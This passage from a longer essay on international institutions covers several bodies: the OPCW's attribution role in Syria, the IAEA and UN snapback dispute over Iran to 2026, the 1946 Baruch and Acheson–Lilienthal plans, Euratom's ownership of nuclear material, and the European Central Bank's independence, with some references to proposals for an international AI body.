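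Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed 71 votes, two thirds of those cast. Russia, Syria and Iran voted against it, and Russia argued that the OPCW was taking over a power that belonged to the Security Council.

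In its first report, in April 2020, the new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports held the air force responsible for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018 and another that year in Douma, which killed 43 people. The team also blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015, which makes it harder to argue that it looked only for evidence against Assad.

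In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. They could do little more themselves, and Wasil notes that the Security Council blocked anything stricter. Reports of chemical attacks became rarer after 2018, but so did major battles. After Assad fell, the new government let OPCW teams visit sites he had never declared.

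The OPCW's new power ended its members' habit of deciding by consensus. They had previously settled nearly everything without a vote, but in November 2018 the annual budget, which included money for the new team, went to a vote and passed by 99 to 27. The five-yearly conferences that review the Convention ended without an agreed final document in 2018 and again in 2023. Members now divide in votes on matters that have little to do with Syria. The loss of consensus matters because the OPCW relies on governments to open their chemical plants, though routine inspections have continued. If the members had insisted on consensus in 2018, Russia could have kept the experts from naming anyone, as it had done with its veto seven months earlier.

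## Iran, 2003 to 2026: what followed the IAEA's findings

Iran's case has gone through the IAEA's full procedure twice. In 2005 and again in 2025 the Board of Governors found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement, and each time it later reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council answered the first report with binding sanctions. It discussed the second in October 2026 and took no action.

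### The first finding and the sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that the government was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran then had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so building Natanz was not a breach. The breaches involved earlier experiments. For months in 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and it rebuilt the interior before allowing them to. The samples still contained enriched uranium. By November 2003 the IAEA had established that Iran had worked for 18 years on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, but the agency had found no evidence of a weapons programme.

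The Board took nearly two more years to call this non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily, and a formal finding would have sent the case to the Security Council. Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant in August 2005, and the Board found it in non-compliance the next month. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The main breaches had been on record since 2003, so the timing depended more on the negotiations than on what inspectors found.

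Russia and China voted for the referral, and the Council acted quickly. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and between December 2006 and June 2010 it imposed four rounds of sanctions, each with Russian and Chinese votes. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and kept enriching. It had 164 centrifuges in its first test array in spring 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013. The UN's sanctions slowed the programme and raised its cost, but the American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks did more economic damage.

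### The 2015 deal and its reversed veto

In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, put two thirds of its centrifuges into storage and accepted the Additional Protocol again. In return the others lifted their nuclear sanctions. The aim was to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so governments would have time to respond if it broke the deal.

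The Western negotiators worried that if Iran cheated after the Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this by having the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) describes the rule, known as snapback. If a party notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by another, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

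Although a veto normally blocks new sanctions, under the snapback provision of resolution 2231 the United States, Britain or France could each restore the old sanctions on Iran by casting a veto alone. Russia and China accepted this when they voted for the resolution, but only for ten years, and the provision was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching to 60% that April. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members, including Britain and France, objected that a state that had left the deal could not use its remedies, and the Council's president took no further step. It remained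 unsettled who decides whether a state still has the right to trigger snapback, and the same dispute arose five years later.

### The second finding and the war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The news agency AP reports that Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026, but the Board voted that month to demand access.

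The Board did not base its finding on Iran's most dangerous material, the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that the IAEA estimated it had enriched to 60%. Iran had declared the plants that made this material, and the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. But uranium at 60% is most of the way to the 90% typical of weapons. Only about seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are of the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Reaching 60% means removing about 988 of the others, and reaching 90% means removing only four more. If enriched to 90%, the stockpile could be enough for about ten bombs.

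Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

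In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by 19 November, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the Board demanded an account of the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The Board may have been right to insist, since the stockpile mattered most, but it lost an arrangement that had begun to work.

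### Snapback in September 2025

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone it if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They thought the Cairo agreement fell short because it set Iran no deadlines, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025).

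On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft fell five votes short, so no permanent member needed to use its veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same vote. On 27 September, New York time, six earlier resolutions came back into force, restoring an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium.

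Russia and China deny that the UN sanctions on Iran were validly restored. They argue that the three European governments had broken the nuclear deal by keeping some of their own sanctions, and had not completed its procedure for settling disputes. They blame the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018 and the bombing in 2025. In their view, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which removed Iran's nuclear programme from the Security Council's agenda.

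The Europeans have the better case on the wording. The rule requires only that a participant notify the Council of a breach it believes to be significant, and all three European states had stayed in the deal. UN staff also treat the sanctions as restored. The objection about good faith is harder to dismiss, because the Europeans argued in 2020 that a government could lose the right to use snapback through its conduct. But withdrawing from an agreement is different from failing to carry out part of it.

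### From the second war to the second referral

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, DiCarlo (2026) told the Security Council that by June the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" at every declared nuclear facility in Iran. The term refers to the unbroken record that inspectors build from counts, cameras and seals. The IAEA judged that it could not recover this record for some items, including centrifuge parts. If inspectors return, they will have to base a new inventory partly on Iranian documents that they cannot fully check.

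In mid-June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that could have led to a settlement. It provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi as saying that inspections would go ahead. But the two governments missed their 17 August deadline for a final agreement. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

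| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | First finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | First report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| June 2025 | Second finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025 | Demand for an account of the uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
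| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
| September 2026 | Second report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Support on the Board grew between 2025 and 2026 while the inspectors' access shrank. The 2026 referral received almost as many votes as the 2006 one, but this time two of the three states that voted against it could veto any action by the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, calling the referral "an exercise in futility".

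Eight days later, on 17 September, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the mandate of the panel of experts on Iran sanctions for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Snapback had restored both the panel, which needs regular renewal, and the Council's sanctions committee on Iran, which has no fixed term. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April.

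Britain's ambassador compared this with March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea and ended 14 years of expert reporting. The North Korea sanctions also stayed in force. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team, but it does not report on behalf of the UN. According to The National, the American envoy said the Iran panel, which still had no members, would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, so Russia may have wanted to avoid scrutiny of both suppliers. Snapback protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel meant to monitor compliance.

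Russia and China cannot stop the Security Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In 1945 Evatt had wanted discussion to be exempt from the veto. On 27 October the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting, and Grossi told it that inspectors had been ready to return for months, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

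In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained, according to *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also demanded that the IAEA condemn the strikes. On 5 December Araghchi said that talks with the United States were still possible, but no date for inspections had been set.

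### Weak powers, political use or lost consent

The IAEA's weak powers explain much of the early history. Iran could drop the Additional Protocol twice because it was voluntary, and it left questions about undeclared sites unanswered for years because the IAEA could not impose a penalty that mattered. But in 2016, with no more power than it had in 2006, the IAEA had more access in Iran than in almost any other country. Iran granted that access in return for sanctions relief.

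Iran, Russia and China say instead that Western governments used the IAEA for political ends. In a letter before the June 2026 vote, Araghchi pointed out that attacks had followed the previous June's resolution within 24 hours, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The United States co-sponsored the recent resolutions demanding access to sites it had bombed, and the Board has not condemned the bombing. The delay before the 2005 finding also suggests that governments choose when a breach becomes official.

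This account fits the Board better than the inspectors. Russia and China themselves supported the 2006 referral, and Iran does not deny enriching uranium to 60%. Grossi called it absurd to think an IAEA report would set off a war, and Israel had been planning its attack for months before the Board voted. The vote may have given Israel some diplomatic cover, but it hardly caused the attack. Grossi has also said that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law, though this falls short of the condemnation Iran wants.

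The loss of consent best explains the sudden break in June 2025. Inspectors were visiting Iran's enrichment plants until the day of the attack, so they could estimate the stockpile precisely. Afterwards, telling them where the uranium was might also have told Israel and the United States where to strike. Iran argues that pressing for inspections in wartime is a way to gather intelligence for more strikes, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. But the loss of consent does not explain Iran's evasions before the war. Iran restricted inspections in 2021 in response to the American withdrawal and sanctions, and its silence about the undeclared sites began even earlier.

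Threats of attack also make a state's refusal of inspection harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state wants a bomb, and that states that want one refuse inspection 95% of the time. If peaceful states refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the state wants a bomb to 70%. If fear of air strikes makes peaceful states refuse 90% of the time, a refusal raises that chance only to 21%, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from it.

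Stronger powers over Iran might have helped at the beginning. A compulsory Additional Protocol in the 1990s would have given inspectors the right to take samples at workshops like Kalaye Electric, although they would still have needed to know where to look. Another binding order after 2006 would probably have added little, because the Security Council had already ordered Iran to stop enriching, and Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors. Snapback later allowed sanctions to be restored without a veto, but an arms embargo achieves little when Russia and China, two of the most likely suppliers, deny that it exists.

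An international body with the power to bind Iran's opponents could have made more difference. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage considers it plausible that the 2015 deal, had it survived, would have prevented the crisis of 2025. No international body had the power to make the United States stay in the deal. In September 2025 Iran proposed that the IAEA's members prohibit attacks on nuclear sites, then withdrew the proposal. According to NEI Magazine, an Iranian official said the United States had threatened to cut the agency's funding if the proposal passed.

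Even a unanimous Council has done little to protect inspected sites. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. The Council condemned the attack with American support but imposed no penalty, and Iraq then expanded the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed.

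## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority without a veto

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority, rather than national governments, should own or run enrichment plants everywhere. No government could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Iran, by contrast, owned the enrichment plants that the IAEA inspected, so it could shut the inspectors out.

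### Why inspection looked hopeless

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Seven weeks later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

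The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work. Much of the work needed to make a bomb is also needed to generate nuclear power, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what the government intended. By one estimate, guarding a single large enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new ways of making a bomb. Worst of all, each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

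The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made material for bombs, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built such a plant would break the law, whatever the purpose. This rule would have simplified the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, because the enrichment plant at Natanz would have been a violation in itself.

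The Authority would still do some inspection, mainly to look for secret mines. The consultants thought nobody could hide a whole programme, from mine to bomb. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. The government could presumably still refuse, so the plan was weakest at undeclared sites, where the IAEA later failed in Iraq.

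### The line between safe and dangerous

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Governments and companies could carry out other activities, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, generate power from "denatured" fuel, which was plutonium or enriched uranium mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. A government that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The fuel had to come from the Authority's own reactors, which would also produce power, so about half of all atomic power would stay under international control.

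Some of these technical judgements were too optimistic. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, and most power reactors today use uranium enriched to 5% or less. But it works badly for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from the kind of plutonium that was supposed to be safer. The consultants also thought that nobody would be able to release energy by fusing light atoms for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, although such bombs still need uranium or plutonium to set them off.

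To allow for surprises, the plan had the Authority do its own research and keep reviewing which activities were dangerous. But reclassifying an activity as dangerous would mean taking it away from governments or companies that had invested in it, which would be a political matter even if experts could settle the physics. The consultants left open which changes the Authority could make alone and which would need approval from the UN or individual states.

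### Staff, and plants in many countries

The Authority would give much weight to a fair spread of nationalities when recruiting staff. The consultants expected research to attract better people than police work would, and they compared a pure inspectorate to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. They also expected a visiting engineer helping with a reactor to notice more than an auditor would. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The consultants did not specify a governing board or voting rules, which they thought governments should negotiate.

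In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in the United States. The Authority would place its plants and stockpiles in several countries, so that none had a clear advantage. Barnard and colleagues did not expect UN guards to stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. But a seizure would be an obvious warning to other countries, which would have similar plants on their own soil.

This arrangement could shorten the time a country needed to make a bomb. Starting from nothing would take several years, whereas a country that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, by the estimate that the American delegate later gave the UN. A seizure would at least give other states certain warning. If a secret five-year programme had a 20% chance of discovery each year, they would get a year's notice or more only 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4). But the balance mostly protected countries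 with plants and their allies. A country with neither a plant nor such an ally would have warning but no atomic means of responding.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's 11 members and Canada. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but was more flexible about who would own the mines. His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for having a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without permission. Baruch argued that punishment had to be fast because "the bomb does not wait upon debate," so no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto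 to protect a violator.

He did not explain who would carry out the punishment. The Authority would have no army. As the British government had argued in 1945, punishing a great power would probably mean war. Acheson later wrote that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse. Delegates praised the speech in public, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

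Herbert Evatt, who had led the fight against the veto in San Francisco, was the first chairman of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He supported Baruch's principle, but pointed out that removing the veto from the UN Charter required the consent of all five states that held it. He preferred to give the Authority strong powers under its own treaty, so that it could stop violations before they reached the Security Council. The Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) included Baruch's clause and added that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which the Charter allows without the Council's permission. A group of states could therefore have acted against a violator even with the veto in place.

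### Control first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the use, production and possession of atomic weapons. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that states would have to destroy their stocks within three months of signing. States would also have six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to the press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would work out international controls separately. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so at first the treaty would have disarmed only that country.

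Gromyko rejected the American plan in July. He argued that Washington greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that the Security Council should decide on any sanctions (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). That would have let the Soviet Union veto sanctions against itself.

The United States wanted controls to be working before it gave up its bombs. The Authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium, and later take over bomb-making plants. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

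Whether the ban or the controls came first, one side would have to trust the other. If the ban came first, the United States would destroy its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. If the controls came first, the Soviet Union would show foreign geologists its uranium and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs.

Small alternating steps can make such a bargain less risky. Suppose a government would lose three times as much from being cheated as it would gain from a deal that held. If it has to make its whole concession at once, it should do so only if it is more than 75% confident that the other side will keep its word. If it can risk a tenth of that loss first and stop if the other side does not respond, it needs to be only about 23% confident. The American plan had stages, but it left the most valuable American concessions until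 late.

The Soviet Union would also have had little control over the timetable. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which decided by majority vote, recommended that it should determine when each stage was complete. Ten of its 12 members supported the American plan, so the Soviet Union would have depended on those ten to decide when the United States had to give up its bombs.

### The vote in December

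Baruch pressed for a decision before some of the Commission's members changed at the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a report from the meeting, says that Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make decisions in their own work by majority vote, but insisted on keeping the veto over sanctions.

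The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to an American chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Ten months later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

### Why the plan failed

In December the Soviet Union still wanted the ban first and did not accept international ownership, so Kihss was too hopeful in describing the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect plants in national hands, which was roughly the system Lilienthal's group had rejected. It never offered to accept the March plan without Baruch's clause, as it could have done if that clause had been the real obstacle.

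The American monopoly on atomic bombs made the offer look unequal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a literature review, cites one group of scholars who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States gave it some grounds for this view by continuing to make bombs during the talks and exploding one at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. The consultants had also assured Americans that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. Yet the monopoly was expected to end within five to 20 years, so the Soviet Union could also refuse the plan and wait.

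Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor five days before the December vote. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stalin's wish for a bomb is probably the strongest explanation for the plan's failure, because no change to the voting rules would have removed it. It isn't conclusive, since the Americans were also building bombs while offering to give them up. Even if Stalin's government had not wanted a bomb, it would have found it hard to let foreign geologists travel freely.

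American consent was uncertain too. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The Senate never had to vote on whether an international body should run the atomic plants in Tennessee.

Soviet fears of a Western majority were realistic. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, objects that the United States would clearly have held the majority. The votes in the Commission and later in the Assembly both support that claim.

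A more representative body would not have removed this fear. The Soviet Union and Poland had two of the Commission's 12 votes, or 17%. At the end of 1946 the Soviet bloc had six of the UN's 55 members, or 11%, and it would have needed 19 votes to block a two-thirds majority. Allocating seats by population would have given the Soviet Union about 7%. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no voice, which was a serious gap in the plan's input legitimacy. But filling that gap would have taken decades, and the new members might not have sided with Moscow.

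The Soviet Union wanted protection against being outvoted more than it wanted a wider membership. A double majority, one among Western states and one among Soviet allies, would have provided that protection. This is in effect a veto, but governments could have limited it to political decisions, such as where to build plants and when a stage was complete. Inspectors could then have reported missing uranium without either bloc's approval. Gromyko's concession on majority votes among inspectors suggests that the idea was at least worth exploring. A double majority would have made the timetable fairer, but Stalin would still have refused foreign ownership of Soviet mines, so better representation alone probably could not have saved the plan.

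### What survived in the IAEA and Euratom

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency. Governments would donate some of their uranium to it for peaceful use and keep their own plants and bombs. The IAEA opened in 1957 under a board of governments, but it did not become a large store of uranium. Its Statute lets it own plants and, under some arrangements, require states to deposit surplus bomb material with it, but governments have never put the deposit requirement into practice. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor, for members that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites this fuel bank and the 1946 Authority as precedents for an international body that would develop and share advanced AI.

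The IAEA therefore relies mainly on inspecting national plants, the method that Barnard and colleagues thought offered no prospect of security. They were too pessimistic, because only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But they correctly predicted that inspectors would struggle when a state could lawfully own almost everything it needed for a bomb.

International ownership of nuclear material survived in law in Western Europe. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1957 founding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Article 86 makes plutonium and enriched uranium the property of the Community. Article 87 gives lawful holders an unlimited right to use and consume the material, so a power company treats its fuel much as if it owned it. Euratom does not own natural uranium or material for defence, so France could build its bomb,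 which it first tested in 1960.

Euratom's powers over companies are stronger. Its inspectors check company accounts, and the European Commission can take away a company's nuclear material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under administration after the company accidentally shipped enriched uranium to the United States in containers it believed were empty. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision when the company challenged it. These powers resemble the ones Lilienthal's group wanted, but the Commission used them on a small scale, among allies, and against a company rather than a government with an army.

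When Britain left Euratom, the two agreed to end Euratom's ownership of the nuclear material in Britain. At the end of 2020, more than 100 tonnes of plutonium, the world's largest civil stock, stopped being Euratom's property but stayed in storage in England.

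## The European Central Bank: independent experts with binding powers

Euratom rarely has to use its powers over companies, but the European Central Bank (ECB) takes binding decisions every few weeks without asking any government. The ECB sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, and it is probably the most powerful body of appointed experts that states have ever created by treaty.

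### Appointments, terms and votes

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB, the national central banks and their decision-makers from taking instructions from governments, EU institutions or anyone else. Governments promise not to try to influence them. The IAEA's staff have similar protection, but a board of governments decides what to do about their findings, whereas the ECB's experts also make the final decision.

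The European Central Bank's Governing Council has 27 members. Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), EU leaders appoint the six members of the Executive Board for a single eight-year term, so none of them has to please a government to be reappointed. The other 21 are the governors of the national central banks, who serve at least five years. A country can remove its governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal to the European Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs from his post as governor during a bribery investigation. The Court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not shown it enough evidence.

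The European Parliament questions the ECB's president about four times a year and gives an opinion on appointments to the board, but it cannot block them. In October 2012 it voted against Yves Mersch in protest at an all-male board, but EU leaders appointed him a month later.

Only 21 members of the Governing Council vote at a time. The six Executive Board members always vote, and the governors share the other 15 votes in a monthly rotation. The governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four votes, so each sits out one month in five. The other 16 share 11 votes, so each sits out nearly one month in three. Over time Germany's governor has 3.8% of the votes and Malta's has 3.3%, although Germany has nearly 150 times as many people.

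That would be hard to defend if governors represented their countries, but their job is to judge what suits the euro area as a whole. On the ECB's capital, profits and losses, where national interests openly conflict, the Statute weights the governors' votes by their central banks' shares in the ECB and gives the Executive Board no vote. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) explains that the Council normally decides by consensus rather than formal vote, and that governors without a vote that month can still attend and speak.

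### Fines, licences and credit

Since 2014 the ECB has also directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, more than 100 of them. When Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, the ECB became responsible for four major banks there, according to *Bulgaria becomes 21st EU nation to adopt euro* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice what the bank gained by breaking the rules. It can also withdraw a bank's licence, as it did with Malta's Pilatus Bank in 2018 after American prosecutors charged its chairman with evading sanctions on Iran. Banks can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, but they normally have to comply in the meantime.

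The ECB cannot fine a government, but it can put more pressure on one than a fine would by limiting credit to the country's banks. In June 2015 talks on a new rescue for Greece broke down, and the Greek government called a referendum on the lenders' terms. The ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency loans to Greek banks, and the banks closed the next day for three weeks. Voters rejected the terms, but about a week later the government accepted a rescue on similar terms. No one had threatened force, but Greece could have refused only by printing its own money, which most Greeks did not want.

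### Why governments tie their own hands

In *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems*, Majone (1998) thinks governments hand over such power mainly because elected politicians cannot make believable long-term promises. Politicians want results before the next election, and a new majority can undo what the last one did. Experts' greater knowledge does not fully explain the choice, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them.

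Inflation is the standard example. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. The government is then tempted to let prices rise faster than they expected, because this makes labour cheaper and creates jobs for a while. Suppose the harm from inflation is half the square of its distance from 2%, and each percentage point above what people expected is worth three units to the government. It will then choose 5%, whatever people expect, because above that rate the extra harm exceeds the extra gain. But people learn to expect 5%, so the country suffers 4.5 units of harm and gets no extra jobs. If an independent bank keeps inflation at 2%, the harm is zero.

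Majone adds that credibility matters more across borders, because a government cannot make up for a lack of credibility by using force abroad. An article in Social Europe applies similar reasoning to Italy, which gave up its own currency and inflation target when it joined the euro. The article argues that voters can reasonably limit their own future choices if doing so gets them better results, so delegation need not conflict with democracy.

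*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) argues that the EU looks less democratic than it is because it specialises in work that national democracies also keep away from elections, such as central banking and technical administration. The subjects voters care about most, including health care, schools, pensions and taxes, are still handled mainly at the national level.

But Majone and Moravcsik both had doubts about the ECB itself. Majone thought it should be neither too easy nor too hard for politicians to overrule an independent agency. Parliament could change the law governing Germany's Bundesbank, and in 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed monetary union with East Germany over the objections of the bank's president. Changing the ECB's status generally requires a treaty amendment, which every EU member must accept. Majone thought this was partly justified because a new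 bank had to build a reputation quickly, but he also thought governments could have designed better accountability. Moravcsik called the ECB the most important exception to his defence of the EU and said it was more independent than any known national central bank.

### The objection that the ECB picks winners and losers

Majone's theory works best for policies that leave everyone better off, or at least nobody worse off. He accepted that elected politicians should settle conflicts between values. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, reply that few EU policies leave nobody worse off. They place policies on a scale from pure efficiency to pure redistribution. Product safety standards are near the efficiency end, farm subsidies are near the redistribution end, and interest rates are in between but closer to efficiency.

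The ECB's decisions help some groups more than others, whether or not it intends them to. A one-percentage-point cut in interest rates saves a family with a €200,000 variable-rate mortgage about €2,000 a year, and costs a retired couple with €100,000 in savings about €1,000. Large-scale bond purchases by the ECB also tend to raise the prices of houses and shares, which benefits their owners. The same policies create jobs, mostly for people who own little, so economists disagree about whether the overall effect widens inequality.

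Follesdal and Hix also argue that good results are not enough. A benevolent ruler may produce them, but nobody can be sure that the next ruler will. Elections give leaders a continuing reason to respond to the public, and arguments between parties help people work out what they want. Without an organised opposition that could take over, citizens cannot easily tell a bad policy from a bad system. The history of the euro gives some support to this argument. German voters who disliked the ECB's decisions could not vote for a different Governing Council, but from 2013 they could vote for Alternative for Germany, a new party that wanted to break up the euro.

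Their argument is a stronger case for letting elected politicians set the central bank's goal than for letting them set interest rates, since many democracies with lively oppositions have chosen not to let politicians set rates. The treaty requires the ECB to keep prices stable but gives no figure, so the ECB chose its own target, now 2% inflation a year. In Britain, the government sets the target and the central bank decides how to meet it.

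### The 2012 promise to buy government bonds

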